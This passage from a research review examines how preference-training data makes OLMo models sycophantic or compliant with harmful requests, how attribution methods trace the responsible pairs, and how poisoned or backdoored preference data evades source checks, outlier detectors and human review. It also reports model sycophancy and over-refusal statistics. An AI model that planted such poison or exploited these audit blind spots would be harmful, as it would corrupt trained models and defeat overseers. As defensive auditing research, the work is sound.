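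It is less certain that the teachers' sycophancy is what matters. Refitting the line to the published rates of all 16 combinations gives an $R^2$ of 0.77, but using the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts instead gives 0.82. Both values were also calculated for this report, with sizes taken from the models' names. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The OLMo 2 combinations support the sycophancy explanation, since the smaller, more sycophantic teacher produced the more sycophantic student, but the combinations of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B support the size explanation.

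The correlation also depends heavily on one teacher. Six of the 16 combinations include Qwen3-0.6B, whose sycophancy rate is so close to zero that the log-ratios become extreme, giving these points high leverage. Without them, $R^2$ falls to 0.18 for sycophancy and 0.50 for size. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, but this may not be enough if a size gap has its own effect.

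### Why pair scores missed it

Blank and colleagues also tried to remove the responsible pairs using Goodfire's probe method, which had worked for harmful compliance, but filtering out up to 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy. Looking for the most sycophantic pairs with another method, logit-linear selection, didn't help either. Training on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs it ranked highest raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random ones.

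Scores from *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggest why. The study measured how much further the chosen response pointed in a "sycophancy direction" than the rejected one did, for 1,553 OLMo 3 pairs. The mean difference was 0.020, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.026, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 between pairs. With $\delta$ for the mean and $s$ for the standard deviation,

$$\frac{\delta}{s} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad \frac{\delta}{s/\sqrt{n}} \approx 7$$

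The shared tendency is less than a fifth of the ordinary variation between pairs, and the median difference was zero. We can therefore learn very little from a single pair's score, even though the mean over all the pairs is seven standard errors from zero. Replacing or removing a whole source changes all its pairs at once, so their small effects add up. In contrast, the experiments of Min and colleagues included wrong labels, so individual pairs contained errors that influence scores could detect.

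Filtering works when a minority of pairs has most of the effect. If the effect is spread evenly, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs still leaves about 96,000 delta-learning pairs. That is enough to make the model sycophantic, since training on 75,000 random delta-learning pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 31.1%. The steady rise in sycophancy with the number of randomly chosen pairs is stronger evidence that the effect is spread out than the failed filtering, which an inaccurate score could also explain.

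An auditor could average pair scores within each source to recover the shared tendency, but this average may not predict behaviour. Tülu 3's preference pairs had almost the same mean difference as OLMo 3's, 0.021, yet DPO made Tülu 3 less sycophantic on most measures.

### Was the sycophancy already there?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* argues that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. It tests OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, at successive training stages on three benchmarks. SycEval challenges correct answers to maths and medical questions with a specific wrong answer. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with an opinion in the user's self-description, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in personal advice, including how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts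 a questionable premise.

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The table shows these results beside those of Blank and colleagues, with the SFT checkpoint's rate first and the rate after preference training second.

| Measure | Study | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 |
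|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge without an alternative answer | Blank and colleagues | 12.5 → 31.6% | 11.4 → 7.0% | Not tested |
| Challenge naming a wrong option | Blank and colleagues | 97.5 → 96.7% | 71.4 → 61.2% | Not tested |
| SycEval | *Don't Blame The Preferences* | 60.5 → 63.8% | 50.9 → 45.1% | 53.4 → 48.0% |
| Perez | *Don't Blame The Preferences* | 79.6 → 81.8% | 84.8 → 92.0% | 91.8 → 91.8% |
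| ELEPHANT | *Don't Blame The Preferences* | 83.9 → 87.9% | 74.5 → 73.7% | 76.6 → 74.2% |

The two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that Tülu 3 became less likely to abandon correct answers during DPO, and that OLMo 3 changed little when the user proposed a specific wrong answer. OLMo 3 became much more likely to abandon correct answers only when the user expressed doubt without offering an alternative, which none of the three benchmarks tests. Blank and colleagues also used only questions that all 49 of their models had answered correctly, about 7% of the exam, so their results apply to fairly easy questions.

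SmolLM3 is a possible counterexample to the teacher explanation. Part of its preference data pairs responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, both in reasoning mode, but its sycophancy did not rise on any of the three benchmarks. However, SmolLM3 was evaluated with reasoning off, and it has no result on the measure where OLMo 3 changed most.

Expressing one score as a percentage of another also understates changes near the top of a scale. When Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, the share of answers that did not side with the user fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. The ELEPHANT average hides opposite changes in OLMo 3. On posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised emotional validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and indirectness from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered acceptance of the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. Of these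 three measures, the average includes only emotional validation.

The study also uses its sycophancy direction to compare training datasets. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but OLMo 3 was trained on 17 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in all three model families were SFT datasets. This comparison is weak evidence about what causes sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths word problems about invented people. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4. Comparing example counts also assumes that an SFT example and a preference pair have equal effects, but in Blank and colleagues' experiments, the same chosen responses had about twice the effect when used in DPO with rejected responses as when used in SFT.

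Still, preference data can't be the only source of sycophancy. Of the training stages after SFT, the final reinforcement learning stage increased OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions the most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, and that stage uses no preference pairs. Also, much of the SFT data was written by other models that had already gone through preference training. A bias from those models' preference data could reach a new model through SFT, and an audit of the new model's preference mixture would not find it.

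## Which preference sources change refusals and harmful compliance?

OLMo 2 7B learned to fulfil certain harmful requests during DPO, and 8% of its preference pairs account for more than half of that change. The probe method worked well on this behaviour, but Blank and colleagues reported that it failed to find the pairs behind sycophancy in the newer OLMo 3.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

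OLMo 2 7B refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refuses every time, but the DPO model complies in 95% of attempts. Goodfire took 120 harmful requests with this kind of formatting instruction from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model answered each request 100 times, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were harmful. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the behaviour more strongly, but the retraining experiments used the 7B model.

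Goodfire ranked all 378,000 preference pairs with its probe, changed the data in one of three ways, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four generating models | 84% |

The highest-ranked pairs mostly have a harmful or crude request as the prompt, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses. One of the top five prompts is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked pairs have similar prompts but the opposite labels. In one, the user asks for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and the chosen response declines.

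GPT-4o produced both the labels that favour compliance and those that favour refusal. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and the rejected response was picked at random from the rest. The mixture therefore teaches the model to comply with some borderline requests and to refuse others that are no worse. Goodfire found the same conflict when it clustered pairs without looking for any particular behaviour. One cluster of harmful prompts had pairs that rewarded compliance and another had pairs that rewarded refusal, but the model had become more compliant on both.

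The 78% reduction from swapping labels is weaker evidence about the cause than the 63% reduction from removing pairs. Swapping a pair's labels removes what the pair taught and also teaches the opposite. Thousands of new pairs that reward refusal would probably make any model refuse more, whether or not the original pairs had caused the problem. To a first approximation, swapping a pair should change the model twice as much as removing it. That would be more than enough to eliminate the behaviour, but about a fifth of it remained. Either other pairs also support it, or the model generalises from data that the probe does not rank highly.

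Both interventions slightly increased over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The pairs at the bottom of the ranking include refusals of harmless requests, which may explain the increase, because these refusals have more influence once the pairs that reward compliance are gone. Swapping labels also slightly lowered the model's score on grade-school maths problems.

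### Probe, gradients or a judge

Goodfire compared its probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One was the version of LESS adapted to DPO, which compares gradients. The other used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for the two responses in each pair.

| Method | Computing time | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12 H100-hours | $30 |
| Adapted LESS | 128 H100-hours | $320 |
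| Judge | None reported | $500 |

When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced harmful answers more than the other methods did. LESS and the judge both did better when it removed only 3,000, so the probe's advantage depends on how much data an auditor removes. Asking the judge to consider instruction-following as well as toxicity made no difference. Kowal and colleagues had found on supervised data that methods based on activation vectors can match influence functions in much less time.

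These prices don't include building the probe. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and both checkpoints answered each one 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without. GPT-5-mini then scored the 3.2 million answers, and only 150 requests showed the behaviour cleanly enough to use. At the judge's price of $500 for about 756,000 responses, scoring these answers would have cost around $2,100. LESS used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't need them. The probe is therefore much less expensive only if the auditor already has examples of the behaviour or plans to reuse them.

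### Which models wrote the answers?

The 84% reduction comes closest to identifying a dominant source because Goodfire removed pairs according to which models generated the responses, rather than how high each pair scored. Goodfire calculated the share of each of the 20 models' chosen responses that were among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed every pair involving any of the four models with the highest shares.

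Goodfire did this with four rankings: the probe, two versions of the judge, and a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 examples individually and keeps the best match. Each ranking gave a different set of four models. The 84% figure comes from the variant probe, whose set was the most effective. Choosing the best of four results after seeing them tends to exaggerate the effect.

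The experiment also removed far more data than the others, about 139,000 pairs if all 20 models contributed equally. Goodfire reports no control of the same size for this result, although it did compare filtering individual pairs with random removal. Dropping four randomly chosen models would be a useful control because it would also reduce the variety of generating models. Goodfire did not remove the four models one at a time either, so any one of them might be responsible for most of the effect or none of it.

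Disagreement between the rankings could mean that some of them are inaccurate. It could also mean that many models wrote compliant answers and GPT-4o preferred those answers whichever model wrote them. In that case, the labelling procedure would be the source to investigate. To test this, an auditor would have to relabel the pairs with a different judge, because GPT-4o judged every pair in the mixture.

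### Less caution or worse judgement?

DPO on newer mixtures also makes models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared refusals before and after DPO in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the models used Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference data, and the largest used Tülu 3's. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

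An auditor needs to know whether a source makes a model less cautious in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. If a model refuses a share $H$ of harmful requests and a share $F$ of harmless ones, its ability to distinguish them is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A model that refuses both kinds of request at the same rate has a $d'$ of 0, whatever that rate is.

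Ettinger and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak imply that OLMo 3 refused 80.9% of harmful and 11.9% of harmless requests at the SFT checkpoint, then 72.5% and 3.6% after DPO. The model refused both kinds less often, but its ability to distinguish them, measured by $d'$, did not get worse and may have improved. The increase in $d'$ from 2.05 to 2.40 is only about 1.8 standard errors, because the test has just 250 harmless requests.

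The HarmBench results are harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues report fewer refusals of harmful requests after DPO, while Ettinger and colleagues report fewer unsafe answers from OLMo 3. Both findings can be right, since a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or providing anything dangerous.

### Finding the pairs in OLMo 3's data

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the responsible pairs without starting from dataset names. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which concepts appeared in each response, then grouped pairs whose responses contained similar concepts, ignoring which response was chosen. For a group $B$ and a concept $m$, they calculated

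$$\Delta_{B,m} = \bar u_m(\text{pairs in } B) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

where $u_m$ is positive if the concept appears more in the chosen response and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. A deleted residual makes the same comparison in its numerator, between one study and the average of the rest. Comparing with the other pairs matters because some concepts appear more often in chosen responses throughout the dataset, for example because those responses are longer.

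Across concepts, the preferences in the data predicted how the model's answers to Dolci prompts changed during DPO, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. A second version of the method, which grouped pairs by prompt and could find groups as small as 0.1% of the data, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. These figures cover many concepts, including formatting, so they are weak evidence about refusals in particular.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the same research, describes the pairs that weaken refusals. Many of their prompts present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the model must play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected response refuses. After DPO, the model also tried to help a user who asked about an illegally modified gun and said the question was for a thriller. Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, attributes part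 of the loss of refusals to such pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues corrected the model more reliably by subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward during training than by filtering out the flagged pairs. Among the methods they tried, only this one fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove the effect of the flagged pairs, whereas correcting the reward can push the model further towards refusal than the data would.

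The effect of another group of pairs was harder to remove. Their prompts request fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen response writes the story and the rejected response politely declines. Bhalla and colleagues removed these pairs by searching for typical phrases, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised data used before DPO, so the preference pairs may have amplified behaviour the model had already learned.

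### Removing parts of a safety mixture

None of these experiments removes each source in turn while measuring both refusals and over-refusal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, though it used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. It studied models that can answer questions about a picture in words or mark an object in it with a point or box. Many models that refuse to answer a harmful question in words still mark the object when asked to point to it.

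The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,068 examples: 120 refusals of harmful requests, 1,400 normal answers to harmless requests that resemble them, and 1,548 ordinary pointing exercises. The safety examples came from two sources, one about direct harm and one about stereotypes. The researchers then started again from the original model and trained it without particular parts of the mixture. The $d'$ values in the table are calculated from the published rates, and the last column shows refusals on MOSSBench, a separate test with 300 harmless requests.

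| Part removed | Refusals left in the data | Harmful pointing requests refused | Harmless pointing requests refused | $d'$ | Over-refusal on MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 96.5% | 3.7% | 3.6 | 24.7% |
| Stereotype source | 70 | 93.5% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Direct-harm source | 50 | 78.5% | 4.0% | 2.5 | 26.3% |
| All safety examples with pointing | 20 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.2 | 27.3% |
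| All safety examples in words | 100 | 94.2% | 4.3% | 3.3 | 55.0% |
| All harmless lookalikes | 120 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 2.4 | 91.3% |
| Ordinary pointing exercises | 120 | 96.1% | 5.3% | 3.4 | 26.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model refused 9.7% of the harmful pointing requests, 1.0% of the harmless ones and 15.3% of MOSSBench. In fine-tuning, 120 refusals (4% of the mixture) were enough to raise the refusal rate on harmful requests to 96.5%, with a moderate increase in over-refusal.

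Over-refusal depends mainly on the harmless lookalikes. Removing the 1,400 lookalikes raised it from 3.7% to 68.0% on the pointing test, while removing the 1,548 ordinary exercises, a set of similar size, raised it only to 5.3%. The lookalikes also helped the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Without them, its $d'$ fell from 3.6 to 2.4, even though it refused almost every harmful request and would therefore score well on a test of harmful compliance.

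Each of the two safety sources partly hides the effect of removing the other. Removing the stereotype source lowered refusals of harmful requests by 3 points, and removing the direct-harm source lowered them by 18. Removing the pointing examples from both lowered them by 95. The comparison isn't exact, because the last experiment kept the safety examples in words, while the other two each removed an entire source. But an auditor who removed one source at a time would have badly underestimated their combined effect.

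An audit that tests only text answers can also miss harmful compliance. When the only refusals left in the fine-tuning data were in words, the model refused 86.5% of harmful requests for an answer in words, up from 78.0% before fine-tuning, but complied with nearly all the pointing requests.

Shayegani and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed, so they did not measure variation between seeds. This hardly matters for changes of 50 points or more. But the differences among MOSSBench scores between 24.7% and 27.3% are about one standard error from the choice of prompts, so they are not evidence about the effects of the smaller sources.

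### Safety features in reward models

When a developer trains a reward model first, an auditor can look for pairs that weaken its preference for safe answers. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the reward model's activations down into 16,384 features. For each feature $i$, they compared its total activation on chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with that on rejected responses, $h_i^-$:

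$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average total activation, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the most distinctive features by how closely they related to safety, and 32 got the highest rating. A pair scores high if its chosen response shows more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones than its rejected response, after adjusting for length.

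Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs or swapped the labels of the highest-scoring ones, then retrained. The results are percentage scores on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two answers higher.

| Change to the pairs | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| Remove a random 4% | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Remove the lowest-scoring 4% | 94.2 | 96.5 |
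| Swap a random 0.5% | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Swap the highest-scoring 0.5% | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| Swap the highest-scoring 5% | 71.8 | 75.1 |

Swapping the labels on about 510 pairs lowered the reward models' safety scores by 8 to 9 points, while swapping them on as many random pairs had almost no effect. General chat scores changed little. A small set of pairs can therefore change how a reward model judges safety, at least when their labels are reversed. As with Goodfire's swaps, we can't tell from this how much the original labels contributed.

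The gains from removing pairs are more relevant to an audit but much smaller, at 1.6 to 1.9 points. They peaked when Shi and colleagues removed 4% of the pairs and were smaller when they removed more, up to 10%, probably because some low-scoring pairs are useful borderline cases. The gains are also close to the limits of the measurement, since two tables in the paper give results that differ by 1.1 points for the same 3B model with 8% of the pairs removed.

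RewardBench's safety score also combines harmful requests, where the better answer refuses, with harmless ones, where the better answer complies. A higher score therefore does not show which improved. Shi and colleagues did not train a language model with the reward models, so the effect on an assistant's refusals remains unknown.

The method also depends on most labels being right. GPT-4o identifies which features concern safety, and the method then counts a feature as safe if it is more active in chosen responses and unsafe if it is more active in rejected ones. If most pairs in a mixture rewarded harmful compliance, the method would treat refusals as the errors.

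### Refusals in supervised data

Refusal was also the exception when Rosser and Lee filtered OLMo 3's supervised data. It was the only behaviour that clearly fell more than it did when examples were removed at random. Probes and a language-model judge worked best as filters. The training examples have no rejected response, so the experiment shows what a model learns by imitation, which may differ from what it learns from preference pairs. The experiment also reproduced OLMo 3's training at a small scale, using 1% of the data.

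Two further tests suggest that the model learned to refuse from particular examples. Training on coding problems alone had not increased refusals, so Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, and the model began to refuse again. Adding the same number of random examples as a control would make this result stronger. They also started the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay" to make it behave more like an assistant. This brought out some of the other behaviours but not refusal.

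In their test with risky financial advice, the judge missed 163 of the 6,000 bad examples, but the retrained model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. Removing every bad example by its source label gave the same result. An auditor may therefore not need to find every harmful example. In this test, an auditor who knew the source of each example would not have needed the ranking, because all the bad examples came from one dataset.

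### Why refusals may be easier to trace than sycophancy

Suppose a mixture of 100,000 pairs raises some behaviour by 10 points, and the pairs' effects add up. If 2,000 pairs cause the whole increase, a good ranking puts them near the top, and removing the 10,000 highest-ranked pairs eliminates the increase. If all 100,000 pairs contribute equally, removing any 10,000 lowers the behaviour by 1 point, so even a ranking based on perfect measurements of each pair's effect does no better than removing pairs at random.

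Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 lies between these extremes, but closer to the first. Removing 8% of the pairs eliminated 63% of it. In OLMo 3, the sycophantic tendency in each pair was small compared with the ordinary variation between pairs, and filtering hardly reduced sycophancy.

It makes sense for refusals to be more concentrated than agreeableness. Most prompts give a model no reason to refuse, so only a few pairs contain examples of when to do so. In those pairs, the difference is obvious because one response refuses and the other complies. By contrast, almost any pair can affect how agreeable a model becomes, through tone, confidence or differences between the models that generated the two responses.

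A behaviour that appears in few examples can still be hard to remove. Only about 0.2% of Rosser and Lee's examples told users that their feelings or concerns were valid, but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say so less often. Their tests suggest that the model learned both this habit and refusal during supervised training, yet filtering removed only the refusals. Sycophancy can also be limited to certain kinds of prompts. Bhalla and colleagues found preference pairs that taught a model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its general sycophancy barely changed during DPO. Their best intervention reduced the flattery on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

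Whether a probe can trace a behaviour to particular pairs may depend as much on how the pairs were labelled as on the behaviour itself. GPT-4o judged all of OLMo 2's pairs, so a single pair could contain a bad decision that a probe could find. Most of OLMo 3's rise in sycophancy came from delta-learning pairs, which nobody had judged individually. The way those pairs were made may therefore have spread the cause across many of them, in which case harmful compliance that came from delta learning would be just as hard to trace. Training on the delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs separately, then using the same probe on both behaviours in each, would help show whether the difference comes from the labelling or the behaviour.

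## Can source checks or data attribution detect deliberate poisoning?

Source checks and data attribution can detect some deliberate poisoning, but both depend on information that an attacker will try to hide. Retraining without a source exposes poison only if most of it is in that source and the auditor's tests trigger the bad behaviour. Attribution needs an example of that behaviour to start from. The pairs behind OLMo 2's harmful compliance and OLMo 3's sycophancy were added without any known intent to harm, so nobody had tried to make them hard to find.

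### What an attacker can plant

A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a flip stands out when the quality gap is 2, because the response now labelled as better had only a 12% chance of being preferred. If the gap is 0.2, that chance rises to 45%, and the flipped label looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

A backdoor makes a behaviour depend on a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a topic in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

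An attacker can also use pairs that look sound individually. Security researchers call poison "clean-label" if a human annotator would agree with its labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all published attacks insert or replace text, and that hardly anyone has studied deletion. Deletion is a realistic threat to preference data because someone who decides which pairs go into a public dataset can influence what models learn from it without writing any text.

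The judge that labels the pairs can also poison the data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a neutral Qwen2.5 7B model wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The continuations were ranked by how much this instruction raised their relative likelihood. The top one became the chosen response and the bottom one became the rejected response. After DPO on these pairs, the neutral model's preference for cats was 5.5 points above that of a control model. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points below. The responses were only numbers from an unbiased model, so the bias came entirely from the labels. The effect was weaker for pandas, and the method needs access to the judge's probabilities.

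### How much poison an attack takes

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on preference training, using DPO on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, 3% of the pairs taught the model to mention a particular name, such as a car brand or a politician, when a trigger was present. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 points (Yi-1.5 9B) to 82 points (Qwen1.5 14B). A second attack combined flipped labels with a trigger in 5% of the pairs to make answers worse in one respect, such as truthfulness.

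Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rise in mentions was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. The effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned pairs.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned to make the model criticise AI whenever a related topic came up. The attack worked to some extent on both models tested, but they criticised AI less often than their preferences between given responses suggested. A model can learn to rank a poisoned response higher without often writing one itself.

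In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the preference pairs used to train image generators. They altered the preferred images too slightly for people to notice, but enough for the model's image encoder to register a hidden concept. For example, the word "fruit" in a prompt was meant to trigger images of strawberries. They tested 24 combinations of two generators, two training methods and six such goals. In 22 of them, the hidden concept appeared in 41% to 97% of the images generated from prompts containing the trigger. The other two combinations, both for anime-style cats on one generator, reached only 2% and 16%, probably because that generator rarely draws in this style.

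The smallest effective amounts of poison come from studies of other training stages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, every model produced gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

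That rule doesn't hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a less direct form of poisoning, also in supervised fine-tuning, and found that the share of poisoned examples determined its success. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

If preference poison needs a 3% share of a mixture the size of OLMo 3's, an attacker has to plant about 7,800 pairs, which would be hard to hide in a small source. If 250 pairs are enough whatever the mixture's size, they make up 0.1% of this one, and adding clean data does not dilute their effect. None of these preference experiments tested so few pairs in so large a mixture.

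### Retraining without the poisoned source

Leave-one-source-out testing works well on the simplest kind of poisoning, and the auditor doesn't need to recognise any individual bad labels. If one annotator pool flips its labels to favour agreement, and the auditor measures sycophancy, removing that pool lowers the measured rate more than removing the same number of random pairs does.

This test fails when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5 14B, the poisoned model mentioned the planted names 78 points more often with the trigger, but its rate without the trigger differed from a clean model's by only 0.12 points on average. The hypothetical audit with four seeds per arm could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more, so it would easily identify the source if the test prompts included the trigger. If they didn't, the source would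 look harmless, because no realistic budget would cover training enough models to detect so small a difference.

Trying out possible triggers may help a little. Fu and colleagues found that the planted behaviour can extend to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so an auditor might find it without guessing the exact phrase. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger.

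Spreading the poison over several sources causes masking. Suppose 250 poisoned pairs are enough for an attack, and two sources contain 300 each. Removing either source leaves 300, so the attack still works. Even an auditor who knows the trigger sees no change until both sources are removed. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than their number, removing one source roughly halves that share and should weaken the attack, so the audit is more likely to detect it.

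Training on random subsets of sources can overcome this masking, but the subsets may have to be small. If 600 poisoned pairs are spread evenly over 23 prompt datasets, each dataset has about 26. A subset of 11 or 12 datasets then contains around 300, which is still enough to produce the behaviour. Only subsets of nine or fewer datasets contain fewer than 250. An auditor who trains only on random halves would find the behaviour in every model and might conclude that it comes from the SFT checkpoint, unless they have also tested the checkpoint with the trigger.

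Grouping pairs by labelling procedure or generating model can put poisoned pairs that are scattered across datasets into one group. For example, if a biased judge like the one in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment labelled pairs from all 23 datasets, removing one dataset at a time would reveal little, while relabelling everything with another judge would remove the bias in one step.

### Looking for outliers

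Anomaly tests compare each source with the others, so they rely on most sources being sound. Suppose six sources raise harmful compliance by 2, 12, 13, 12, 13 and 12 points, each with a standard error of 0.75, and only the first is clean. Its deleted residual is −12.7, far beyond any usual threshold. The five poisoned sources all have residuals below 0.6 in absolute value, so removing the outlier would discard the only clean source.

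Some methods for single pairs, such as SAFER, likewise depend on most labels being right.

Poisoned pairs can also be a minority of the data without looking unusual. Duan and colleagues tested six outlier detectors on their poisoned image pairs. Two used scores from a reward model trained on clean data, either the chosen image's score or the gap between the two images' scores. The other four used the encoder's representation of the images. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs that each kind of detector caught while flagging 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

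| Detector | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two rewards | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Distance of the chosen image from typical images | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Distance of the difference between the images | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, chosen image | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation forest, difference | 0.0% | 1.1% |

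An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate one data point from the rest. Here it did worse than flagging pairs at random.

In a set of 44,900 clean and 900 poisoned pairs, roughly the size of this experiment, the better reward test would flag about 2,245 clean pairs to catch 77 poisoned ones. The best detector would catch 214. Removing everything it flagged would still leave a poisoned share of about 1.6%. In a separate test with one goal and a simpler form of the attack, 1.5% was enough to produce the largest shift in the reward model's average scores. The best detector's result may also overstate its accuracy, because different image generators made the poisoned and clean images, and the detector may have picked up that difference.

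Human reviewers did no better. In 120 pairs, they chose the altered image over a worse one 92% of the time, so their honest choices usually produced the label the attacker wanted. They flagged only one altered image as suspicious. These detection rates come from images and may not carry over to language models, because text has no exact equivalent of imperceptible pixel changes.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

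Attribution doesn't require the poison to be in one source, but it does require an observed behavior to trace back to the data. For a backdoor, someone must first have seen the model misbehave after the trigger. This makes attribution more useful for investigating an incident than for certifying a dataset beforehand.

The group behind the best-known criticism of influence functions has since proposed an alternative. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe RepT (representation gradient tracing), which gives each example a signature made of two vectors:

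$$h(z) = \big[\,H_{\text{last}}(z)\,;\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\big], \qquad \text{score} = \cos\big(h(z_{\text{train}}),\, h(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

$H_{\text{last}}$ is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, and summarises the prompt. $g_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, and indicates how the activation would have to change to produce that response. A high score therefore means a training example resembles the bad case in both its prompt and the start of its response.

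Tests of the method used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, of which 250 (5%) were poisoned. In one test, the poisoned examples answered harmful requests. In another, they contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. For Llama 2 7B, the table shows the share of the 100 highest-ranked examples that were poisoned.

| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
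| Random choice | 5% | 5% |
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Results on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were similar. The gradient methods performed close to chance on backdoors, which Li and colleagues attribute to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples. Gradient size also depends on response length, which distorts scores that do not correct for it. Influence functions did better when the model had learned false facts from 100 of only 1,000 examples. Between 60% and 98% of the ten examples they ranked highest contained the false fact, depending on the model and the fact.

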